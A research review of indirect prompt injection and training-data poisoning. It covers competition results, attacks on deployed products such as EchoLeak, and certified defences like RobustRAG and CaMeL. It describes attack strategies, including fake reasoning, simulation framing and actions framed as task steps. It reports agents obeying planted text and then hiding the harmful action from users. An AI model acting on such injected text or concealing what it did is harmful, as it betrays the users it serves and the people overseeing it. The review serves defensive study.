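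In 2024, researchers at Anthropic described many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a long prompt with invented conversations where an assistant answers harmful questions. The more conversations the prompt contained, the more likely the model was to answer a harmful question at the end. Each conversation is another example of the behaviour the attacker wants, so it makes sense that adding more strengthens the effect. Repeating a command adds no new example, and its main benefit may be to give the agent another chance to read it.

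In Rashidi's results, 15 of the 20 scenarios had a successful attack at one or more of the five depths. As a rough estimate, an adversary who controlled every tool output might therefore succeed 75% of the time instead of 60%. That figure combines separate runs. Nobody ran an agent with all its tool outputs poisoned, and repeating the same command might make the agent more or less likely to follow it.

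Phan and colleagues tested a pair of hostile passages placed at opposite ends of a document. With no defence, the pair succeeded 90% of the time in short contexts and 99% in long ones. The most effective single passage succeeded about 98% of the time in both, which left almost no room for improvement. When the system repeated the user's request after the text, the pair succeeded 16% of the time in short contexts and 40% in long ones, compared with 80% and 69% for that single passage. But the pair was also worded differently, because the researchers had written it to get past a particular filter, so these results can't show whether repeating a hostile instruction helps the attacker.

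Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Divide and Inject* that agents can also act on an instruction that an adversary has split across several tool outputs.

### Wording and training matter most

No study has varied the adversary's share of the context, the attack's position and wording, and the model together, so ranking these factors means comparing results from different experiments. The model's training and the attack's wording appear to explain the most variation in attack success. The type of file or page comes next and can matter as much in some tasks, while the adversary's share of the context explains the least.

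In Phan and colleagues' tests of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model with short contexts and no defence, a plain command succeeded 37% of the time, and one that used an invented conversation to gradually change the subject succeeded 98% of the time. Changing the wording therefore made a difference of 61 percentage points, more than ten times the average effect of reducing the command's share by making the context much longer.

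Rashidi also compared four wordings of the same request, with 20 runs each. The most effective, which told the agent that it was now in a special mode for passing on data, succeeded in 15 runs (75%). The least effective, a plain request with no reason given, succeeded in 5 (25%). The paper reports no significant differences, but Rashidi tested each wording only against the one that claimed authority. Comparing the best and worst directly with Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.004, which remains significant after correction for all six possible comparisons.

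Differences between models are just as large. *IterInject* (2026) refined injections against several models using feedback from failed attempts. Out of the same 248 cases, it succeeded in 86 on GLM-5.1 and 237 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Rashidi's attacks never succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5, but they succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-4o-mini when the first tool output carried the instruction. In nine of Claude Haiku's 20 runs under that condition, however, it answered without using any tool, so the instruction never entered its context. A task that required tool use would be a harder test.

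The effects of a model's training and an injection's wording are difficult to separate, because training can determine which wordings work. When attacks on GPT-4o failed in one of Guo and colleagues' tests, the agent had usually ignored the instruction. It openly refused in fewer than 1% of failures, compared with 33% for GPT-5.4. Three standard attack templates never succeeded against GPT-5.4 in a set of 30 cases. Injections written by the trained attacker and placed in the same locations succeeded in a third of those cases, even though the attacker had practised only against GPT-4o. A developer who tests a new model only with familiar wordings could therefore conclude that it is much safer than it is.

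*SecPO* (2026) reports that the injections that still succeeded after a model was trained against attacks that adapt to it often presented the unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one example, the user asked an agent to repair a software environment. According to a README file, the tests would pass only if the agent also created and ran an extra program with weak cryptography, and the agent did both. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on one benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would often have noticed nothing wrong.

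## Public attack competitions and deployed systems

In most controlled experiments, researchers write a few injections and run each many times. Public competitions let hundreds of people search for wordings that work, and reports on commercial products show what outsiders have achieved with access that anyone could get. In both settings, adversaries have redirected agents with as little as one email or web page. A single attempt against the best-defended models now rarely succeeds, but an adversary who can keep trying has much better odds.

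### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with government institutes and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to redirect agents built on 13 models, for prizes totalling $40,000. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or control a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant writes part of a marketing email in the inbox and must use it to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary.

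Participants had more information than most real attackers. They could read the conversation up to the injection, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and saw how the agent responded before they tried again. But they could write in only one fixed place, and the agent had to take the harmful action in its next turn. The organisers asked developers to switch off any filters they normally put around their models, so the results are for the models alone.

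Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts (3.2%), including at least one against every model. The success rate was 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8% for Kimi K2, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. These rates count all attempts, but participants saw the agent's response before choosing whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of them. Of the submitted attacks, 12.8% succeeded.

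More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Across all the models, scores on that test correlated only weakly with attack success (−0.31), and the correlation could easily be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability, which agrees with the controlled tests of hidden instructions.

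In most scenarios, an attack also had to deceive the user. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then judged whether the agent's reply gave the attack away. Seven scenarios used only the program. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the overall rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% of harmful actions passed the second check, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The Arena's rates are therefore likely to be two to four times lower than those from a test that ignores the reply.

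Dziemian and colleagues also sorted the attempts into 27 broad strategies. The most successful strategy, which plants fake reasoning for the agent to adopt as its own, worked 4.3% of the time, not much more than the overall rate of 3.2%. Wording made a much larger difference in controlled tests, so these categories may be too broad to capture what makes an injection work.

### Practising on one model to attack another

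Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all 13 of its models and two others, to test whether an adversary who can't experiment on the target agent could practise on a different one. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than in the competition because every attack had already worked on at least one model.

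Attacks that had beaten strong defences transferred best. The 44 attacks in the set that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, concludes that someone who defeats the most robust model can probably defeat all of them. That may be right, but 44 attacks is a small sample, and participants often reused ideas that had worked elsewhere, which could exaggerate how well attacks transfer.

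When attacks transfer, an adversary also has to write less new text for each target. One participant wrote 63 slightly different versions of a single template, and these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The template presents the conversation as a simulation whose settings the injected text controls.

The Arena did not vary how much of the context participants could write, so it can't show whether longer injections work better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a competition that rewarded short injections. Participants attacked agents in AgentDojo's simulated workplace tasks, and each success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used. The shortest successful injection on each challenge also earned a $200 prize, which others could take by finding a shorter one. The winning length is an upper limit on the number of tokens an adversary needs for that challenge.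 But it doesn't show how often such a short injection works, and a longer one might succeed more reliably.

### Trying again instead of writing more

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose an injection of 100 tokens succeeds 1% of the time, and the adversary sends it in 100 emails that an agent reads in separate runs. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Repeated attempts can therefore raise the adversary's chance of success without increasing their share of any context, since each still contains at most 100 hostile tokens. In controlled tests, even a tenfold change in the share of a context changed the success rate by only a few percentage points.

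The formula usually overestimates how much repetition helps, because attempts are not independent and some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If an injection works 2% of the time in half of all tasks and never in the rest, its average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts on each task, it will have succeeded at least once in only 43% of them, while the formula gives 63%. In the extreme case, an injection that always works in one task out of 100 and never in the others gains nothing from repetition.

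Repeated attempts can raise an attacker's chance of success much less than they would if each attempt were independent. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 for an agent that controlled a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts produced at least one success 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 17.8% chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach 79%.

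The Arena shows the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, an average of 324 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, participants would be expected to succeed at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in only 13. Participants could choose which scenarios to attack, so an uneven spread of attempts may explain part of the gap.

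When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had first worked on, at least half worked again. The average attempt on these models succeeded far less often, so most of the uncertainty must be about whether an adversary has found the right words for a task. Sending a hundred different injections is therefore much more useful than sending a hundred copies of a poor one.

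Other kinds of dependence can help the adversary, since people learn from failed attempts and may do better on later ones. The number of successful attacks in the Arena rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, and Dziemian points out that it showed no sign of levelling off. These totals combine many tasks and participants, so they don't show that persistence would eventually work on any particular task. Attackers outside a competition also risk discovery each time they fail. A company might not notice one strange email, but it could easily notice a hundred and block the sender.

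### Rates that developers publish

A developer can make an attack success rate look high or low by choosing how many attempts to allow, so the rates in this table are comparable only within the same test.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks | 1 | Not stated | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | 1 | Not stated | 0.21% |
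| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 attacks from the Arena | 15 per scenario | Not stated | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks from the Arena | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a computer by its screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a computer by its screen | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a computer by its screen | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
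| Gemini 3 Pro | 2,679 attacks from the Arena | 1 | Off | 16% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Gray Swan ran the tests that used Arena attacks, including the one on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The Claude figures are from February 2026 and don't describe Anthropic's current models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a much more recent model.

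The 8.5% figures for GPT-6 Astra and for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the competition measure different things. Gemini's is the share of all participants' attempts that succeeded, including many poor attacks. Astra's is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, using attacks that Gray Swan had selected. If attempts on the same scenario were independent, a single attempt on Astra would succeed at least 0.6% of the time on average, and more often if some scenarios were much easier to attack than others.

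OpenAI's internal tests show a larger improvement. If each attempt were independent, an adversary would need about 18 tries for an even chance of success against GPT-5.6 Sol and about 330 against GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and tested it on GPT-Red's evaluations, so Astra may do less well against people who attack in other ways. The Arena attacks are a more independent test, but they date from early 2026, before Astra's release, so their writers could not adapt them to its weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues note that adapted attacks have defeated several defences with previously reported attack success rates of 0%.

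The kind of agent can matter as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but one attempt in six succeeded when the same model controlled a computer through its screen. In the Arena, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it controlled a computer and 8.9% when it called tools. Across all models, coding agents were only moderately safer. Attacks on them succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 3.1% for computer control and 4.8% for tool use. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding scenarios, which came from real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training more closely.

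Safeguards help, but they may not stop an attacker who can try repeatedly. For Claude Opus 4.6, they cut the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. None of these tests measures how likely a real company is to suffer an attack, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also cautions.

Newer competitions may come closer to normal use. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan held further rounds of the Arena until August 2026 and has organised a three-week public contest against production agents. Attacks in that contest must get past both the model and the software that companies put around it.

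### One email, one sentence, one page

An outsider may need to control very little of a commercial product's input to redirect it. In June 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. An outsider only had to send an employee one email containing instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email and follow the instructions, which could make it put confidential information into a web address that the employee's browser then contacted without a click. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

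One email is a tiny share of most mailboxes, but Copilot's search could retrieve it alongside the confidential files the adversary wanted. Aim Labs explained that a long email covering many subjects would match more of the employee's questions, because the search splits emails into passages. The added length therefore made Copilot more likely to read the instructions, but not necessarily to follow them.

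Dziemian and colleagues also cite published attacks on ChatGPT's long-term memory, the coding agent Devin and ChatGPT Operator, which uses a web browser. Like EchoLeak, these were demonstrations by security researchers. They show that small amounts of text could redirect the products, but not how many other attempts failed, because people rarely publish failures.

In July 2025, Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research manuscripts from 14 institutions. The instructions were one to three sentences long, often in white or tiny letters, and told AI reviewers to write a positive review. Instructions of that length would typically make up well under 1% of a 10,000-token manuscript. Nikkei could not tell from its search whether they had changed any reviews, but similarly short commands often worked in Liu and colleagues' tests of paper reviews.

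Planted web pages have also changed chatbots' answers. In December 2024, the Guardian built an imitation product page containing negative reviews and asked ChatGPT's search feature about it. When the page also contained hidden instructions to be favourable, ChatGPT gave a positive assessment. The adversary in this test controlled the whole page the user asked about, so little material from other sources could contradict the instructions.

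A page can also mislead chatbots without containing any instructions. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an invented ranking of technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs, with himself in first place. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers were repeating it as fact, though Claude was not. The page was a negligible share of the web but probably almost all of the web's content on that question. Changing an answer about a subject that thousands of reliable pages discuss would presumably have been much harder, as the experiments with planted documents suggest.

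The total harm from injections also depends on how often agents encounter them. Dziemian argues that even a 0.5% success rate is serious because a deployed agent may read thousands of outside items a day. But that rate applies only to items that contain an attack, and most don't. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 items a day and one in 10,000 contains an injection with a 0.5% chance of success. An injection would succeed against that agent about once every 2,000 days. A million such agents would suffer about 500 successful attacks a day. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and neither the Arena nor the developers' tests measure the real share. Searching the web for typical injected commands could give a rough estimate, but it would miss injections that read like ordinary text and count harmless examples in security articles.

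### Poisoning training data from outside

Reaching a model's training data takes more steps, since hostile text must first survive collection and filtering. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2024) estimates that, for some image datasets, about $60 would have bought enough of the expired domains they list to replace 0.01% of the images, or 40,000 in a dataset of 400 million. The price depends on how many listed domains have expired, and publishers can block this method by checking that files have not changed since they made the list.

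An adversary can also add text to pages that other people own. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections, where automated accounts could post the same claims on many sites. They simulated the attack and did not post anything on real websites. To estimate the chance that a comment would reach a training set, they multiplied three probabilities:

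| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| A crawled page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page then passes the filters for language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

The first probability comes from a sample of 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train models. The filters come from one openly published dataset, Dolma 3, and other developers' filters could be stricter. Some sites would also reject automated comments, which the sample could not show.

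At 0.13%, an adversary would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data. Most of those pages have no comment section, so an adversary who tried only pages with one would need about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues took the figure of 250 from Souly and colleagues' experiments, but the simulated comments averaged only about 38 words, or 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens for the documents in those experiments. If the amount of text matters, not just the number of documents, an adversary would need about 8,400 poisoned pages in the training data, or about 210,000 comments on pages with comment sections. Someone with automated accounts could still post that many, but a website could notice them much more easily.

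Controlling only a small share of each page may help the adversary get past the filters. The filters evaluate a whole page, so a comment can pass because the article above it is well written. In the simulation, pages with poisoned comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the same kind of page with its original comments. Advertisements were useless for poisoning because Common Crawl saves a page before its advertisements load. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but left about two thirds of the false claims intact.

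Graf and colleagues then tested whether comments that got through would have any effect. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing short questions and answers that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the chosen company, compared with a model trained on clean data. The experiment used no trigger, so it tested a general preference.

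They set the amount of poison as a share of tokens, but the models also trained on different amounts of data, about 40 tokens for each parameter. That makes it possible to compare models that read nearly the same number of poisoned tokens at very different shares:

| Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Parameters | Share of training tokens | Rise in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
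| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

In both comparisons, the share differed tenfold but the effect was almost the same. But at a fixed share of 0.001%, the effect rose from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which read 20 times as many poisoned tokens. The number of poisoned tokens therefore predicts these results much better than their share does. This is somewhat surprising, because clean data weakened other dispositions that had no trigger. One possible explanation is that ordinary web text rarely compares these companies. The larger models may also have learned more from each example.

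Later training removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. After Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the models on clean conversations, the largest model's rise in preference at the highest dose fell from 19.0 points to 2.6, and the smallest model's fell from 18.6 to 7.4. With only 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies, a difference of two or three points could be noise. An adversary who posts comments promoting a company may therefore get them into the training data and still have little influence on the finished chatbot, at least with models of this size.

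## Defences that prove a limit on an adversary's influence

Adding honest material to an ordinary model's input rarely weakens an attack in proportion to the amount added. Some defences are designed to change this, and come with a proof of how much hostile input they can tolerate. Most of them divide the input, process each part separately and combine the results, for example by voting, so that a few bad parts can't change the answer. Others assume that hostile text will mislead the model and restrict what it can do after reading that text. Both approaches make a system less useful, and voting can also reject a correct answer that appears in only one document.

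### A vote of separately trained models

Suppose a developer divides a training set into 100 parts and trains one model on each. The models vote on how to label a picture, and 70 choose A while 30 choose B. An adversary who adds one poisoned example affects only the model that trains on it. At worst, that model switches from A to B, which narrows the gap by two votes. After 19 switches, A still leads by 51 to 49, and after 20 there is a tie. So 19 or fewer poisoned examples can't change the answer, whatever they contain.

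*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proves this for any number of models. In its version, the class with the lower number wins a tie, so the limit here is 20 if A has the lower number. Adding or deleting an example counts as one change towards the limit. Altering an example counts as two, because the altered version may go to a different model. The method assigns each example to a model using only that example's content, so an adversary who adds examples can't change which models the honest ones go to.

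*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the proof also covers backdoors if the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data. If 70 of the 100 clean models still choose A when the picture contains the trigger, the adversary needs at least 20 poisoned examples to change the result.

Certified accuracy is the fraction of test inputs that a system gets right and would provably still get right under any attack within a given limit. Levine and Feizi trained 50 models on CIFAR-10, each on about 1,000 of the 50,000 training pictures, and had them vote on each test picture. Certified accuracy was 50% when the adversary could add or delete nine training pictures, or 0.018% of the training set. With no attack, the vote was right 70% of the time, while similar networks trained on the whole set are right more than 90% of the time.

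Using more models raises the highest possible limit but gives each model less training data. With 250 models, accuracy without an attack fell to 56%, and the number of changes tolerated at 50% certified accuracy fell from nine to five. Handwritten digits are easier to learn from a few examples, so 1,200 models with about 50 pictures each were right 96% of the time and tolerated 448 changes, or 0.75% of the training set.

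These results fit the lethal dose conjecture, which says that easily learned tasks tolerate more poisoned data. Wang and colleagues point out that, if the conjecture is true, voting by the most data-efficient models comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) somewhat increases the amount of poison that voting provably tolerates by using each example to train several models.

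The defence loses much less accuracy when part of the data is protected. If an adversary can change the labels but not the pictures, every model can learn from all the pictures and use only the labels in its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models trained this way were together provably right on half of the test pictures with up to 392 labels changed, and were right on 89% without an attack.

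To guarantee an answer from language models against the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, a developer would need to divide the training data among at least 500 models, even if they all agreed on the answer. With 500 models, the largest training set in that experiment would give each one 520 million tokens, less than a tenth of the smallest set.

### Covering parts of a picture

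An adversarial patch is confined to one region, so a defender can remove it by covering that region, but doesn't know where it is. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) solves this with a set of overlapping masks, at least one of which hides the whole patch wherever it is. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, 36 masks of 64 by 64 are enough.

The defence classifies the picture once under each of 36 masks. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label. If they don't, it takes each masked picture that produced a minority label and classifies it again with every mask added in turn as a second mask. If the picture's label never changes, the defence outputs that label. If no minority label passes this test, it outputs the majority label.

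Suppose the classifier would label the original picture correctly under every pair of masks. If the first mask hides the patch, the patch stays hidden under every second mask, so the correct label passes the test. If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks hides it and the classifier gives the correct label, so a false label can't pass. The defence therefore returns the correct label wherever the patch is and whatever it shows. Unlike a majority vote, it would do so even if the patch fooled the classifier under 35 of the 36 masks.

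On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best version was right 83.9% of the time with no attack, compared with 84.8% for the same classifier without the defence. Certified accuracy was 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, and 20.5% against one covering a quarter of it. The main drawback was computing time, at about 0.67 seconds per picture. A version that took 0.08 seconds had a certified accuracy of 44.3% against the 2% patch.

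The guarantee depends on the number of patches as well as the share of pixels they cover. In a test on 500 photographs, certified accuracy was 63% against one patch covering 2% of the picture, but 46% against two patches covering 1% each. The defender must also assume a maximum patch size in advance, and the proof no longer applies if the real patch is larger. Overestimating the size is safer, since it lowers certified accuracy gradually and barely affects accuracy on clean pictures.

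*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to classifiers that list several objects in one picture. Screenshots would be harder, because a mask might cover the one button or price an agent needs.

### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, a defence for models that search a document collection. The model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately, or replies "I don't know". The software extracts keywords from the answers and counts how many answers contain each one. The model then writes a final answer from the common keywords, without seeing the passages again. With ten answers, a keyword must appear in at least two to be used, so a single hostile passage can't introduce a false name that no other passage supports.

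Xiang, Wu and colleagues calculate the certificate by working out which keywords the adversary could push over or under the threshold, generating the answer for every possible combination and taking the worst. On 100 questions about recent news, with one hostile passage among ten, certified accuracy was 38%. Without an attack, the defended system's accuracy was 71%, compared with 69% for the undefended system. Certified accuracy rose to 71% when the questions were multiple choice and the software could count votes, so much of the difficulty comes from combining free text.

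A certificate gives the worst case, and real attacks often do less damage. When the researchers planted one hostile instruction among the passages for the same news questions, the defended system answered correctly 72% of the time and gave the adversary's answer 15% of the time.

The guarantee no longer holds when five of the ten passages are hostile. Zou and colleagues' attack, which plants five texts per question, would usually reach or come close to that number. The proof limits the effect of hostile passages once the search has returned them, but not how many it returns.

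Later methods keep more of the original text, which usually helps accuracy, but their proofs need stronger assumptions. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a separate answer from each passage. A second model checks these answers for contradictions, and the software selects the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked passages. The main model then reads the selected passages together. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, accuracy on the news questions was 76%, compared with 77% for an undefended system and 71% for RobustRAG. The corresponding scores for writing short biographies were 80, 81 and 61 out of 100.

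The proof for this method assumes that at most a fifth of the passages are hostile and that the contradiction detector rarely makes mistakes. With eight honest passages out of ten, the detector must wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers less than about 6% of the time. With 80 out of 100, the limit is about 0.6%. The detector was 91% accurate on an ordinary test of contradictions and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests used different material, but they make it doubtful that the detector is accurate enough for the proof to apply.

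In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measure how each passage changes the internal state of a separate model, then discard the passages whose effects differ most from the others. They prove that this removes every planted passage if planted passages are a minority and their effects differ enough from those of the rest. A user can't check the second condition without already knowing which passages are planted. In tests with one planted passage among ten, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time. When there was no attack, the defence reduced accuracy by between 0 and 15 percentage points, depending on the test.

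*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares many small groups of retrieved passages and chooses one that is close in meaning to most of the others. Its proof requires more than half of the possible groups to contain no hostile passage. With groups of two drawn from ten passages, the proof allows two hostile passages, which leave 28 of the 45 groups clean, but not three, which leave only 21. The proof limits only how far an adversary can move the vector that represents the selected text. Changing a date or a name could move the vector only slightly, so the proof does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

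### Making the share matter

The table compares the three defences that guarantee a correct answer. The undefended figures for Deep Partition Aggregation are typical of similar networks trained on the whole training set.

| Defence and test | Adversary controls | Accuracy without defence or attack | Accuracy with defence, no attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Partition Aggregation, CIFAR-10 | 9 of 50,000 training examples (0.018%) | Over 90% | 70% | 50% |
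| Deep Partition Aggregation, digits | 448 of 60,000 training examples (0.75%) | Over 99% | 96% | 50% |
| PatchCleanser, ImageNet | One square, 2% of pixels | 85% | 84% | 62% |
| PatchCleanser, ImageNet | One square, 25% of pixels | 85% | Over 80% | 20.5% |
| RobustRAG, news questions | 1 of 10 passages | 69% | 71% | 38% |
| RobustRAG, news questions | 5 of 10 passages | 69% | 71% | 0% |

Clean data gave little protection in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but it can protect when models trained on separate parts of the data vote on the output. If each model needs 1,000 examples, a million examples are enough for 1,000 models, and a vote of 700 to 300 can tolerate 199 poisoned examples. Ten million examples are enough for 10,000 models, and a vote of 7,000 to 3,000 can tolerate 1,999. The tolerable share is about 0.02% in both cases, so an adversary needs ten times as many poisoned examples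 when the training set is ten times as large.

In this system, an adversary's influence depends on the share of examples it controls, because each example gets only one vote. This limit works much like forcing values into a fixed range, which raises the breakdown point of a mean. The honest votes must also answer the same question as the hostile ones. Xiang, Wu and colleagues found that retrieving more passages raised certified accuracy, but that the gains could be smaller beyond ten passages because lower-ranked ones contained less relevant information. A developer who wants to protect a system by diluting hostile input therefore has to add independent evidence about the question and combine it so that no single source can dominate.

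### When one document holds the answer

A defence that provably prevents any single passage from changing a system's answer also prevents a single true passage from changing it. Suppose nine web pages describe a medicine as safe and a tenth, published this morning, reports its recall. A vote among the ten would discard the recall notice, as it would a forgery, because the other nine pages outnumber it. Certified accuracy can be high only when several sources repeat the right answer.

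Xiang, Wu and colleagues accept this limit. They argue that even a person can't answer reliably from the passages alone unless useful passages outnumber hostile ones. But a person would often believe one notice from a medicines regulator over nine blogs. Their proof doesn't account for this because they assume an adversary can manipulate signals such as dates and search rankings.

Giving trusted sources more weight helps when the answer depends on one document, but it also makes those sources more useful to an adversary, who can control the answer by controlling a source with enough weight to overrule all the others. Shen and colleagues tested a version that samples higher-ranked passages more often. With Mistral 7B on the news questions, accuracy was 72% when the hostile instruction was in the last of 50 passages but 54% when it was in the first.

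Questions that require combining facts from two documents, such as those in HotpotQA, are also difficult for these methods. In Quan and colleagues' tests without an attack, RobustRAG lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 73% to 57% with Mistral 7B and from 76% to 55% with Llama 3.1 8B. On MS MARCO, Mistral's accuracy rose from 82% to 87%. Reading passages in groups would let a model combine some facts, but each hostile passage would then corrupt the answer from its whole group. Xiang, Wu and colleagues suggest splitting a complicated question into simpler ones and voting on the answer to each.

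Much of an agent's work depends on a single document. If a user asks what time their flight leaves, only one email in the inbox has the answer. The agent can't answer if a defence counts the irrelevant emails as votes, but if the defence ignores them, one email determines the answer, and a forged email could do the same. RobustRAG makes a similar compromise by lowering its keyword threshold when few passages produce an answer. With five answers or fewer, a keyword has to appear only once.

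### Limiting what untrusted text can do

For such tasks, a defender can let one document supply the answer but restrict which actions the document can influence. The CaMeL system (Debenedetti et al., 2025) does this by separating an agent's plan from the material the agent reads.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the report he requested, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the report. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that reads the notes, finds the address and file name, opens the file and sends it. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the notes and fills in these two values. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against fixed rules.

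An instruction in the notes to delete every file has no effect, because the program has no step that deletes files and the second model can't add one. This is true whether the instruction has ten words or fills the whole document. Hostile text in the notes can still replace Bob's address with the adversary's. A rule that the report may go only to people who already have access to it would block the email or make the agent ask the user first.

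*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts these checks with an ordinary sandbox, which either allows an agent to send email or doesn't. If it does, an injected instruction can make the agent send private data in a plausible message. The paper also warns that it is hard to prove strong guarantees about where information can flow in CaMeL's programs, because of how their restricted form of Python handles errors and data types.

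Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The average loss is modest, but CaMeL cannot complete some kinds of request at all. For example, if a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, the plan has to come from the email, which CaMeL prevents.

Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels to decide what an agent may do. Every piece of data has one label for how far to trust it and another for who may see it. In the basic version, once an agent reads an untrusted web page, its conversation is labelled untrusted from then on, and the rules may forbid it to send messages or make payments. One untrusted sentence triggers the same restrictions as a thousand pages. The restrictions also apply when the untrusted page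 is harmless, which can stop a legitimate task.

Their full system, FIDES, lessens this drawback by storing a tool's result in a variable, a named container that the agent can pass to another tool without reading its contents. It does this only when reading the result would make the conversation less trusted or more confidential. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the agent can't base an action on the hidden contents without further secure processing.

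When the agent needs to know something about a variable's contents, FIDES can have a model inspect the variable and force its answer into a fixed format. If the only permitted answers are yes and no, an adversary can convey at most one bit through the hostile text, however long it is. A choice among 16 folders would allow four bits. These limits prevent the adversary from using the text to dictate a new command, but a single bit may be enough if the question is whether to approve an invoice.

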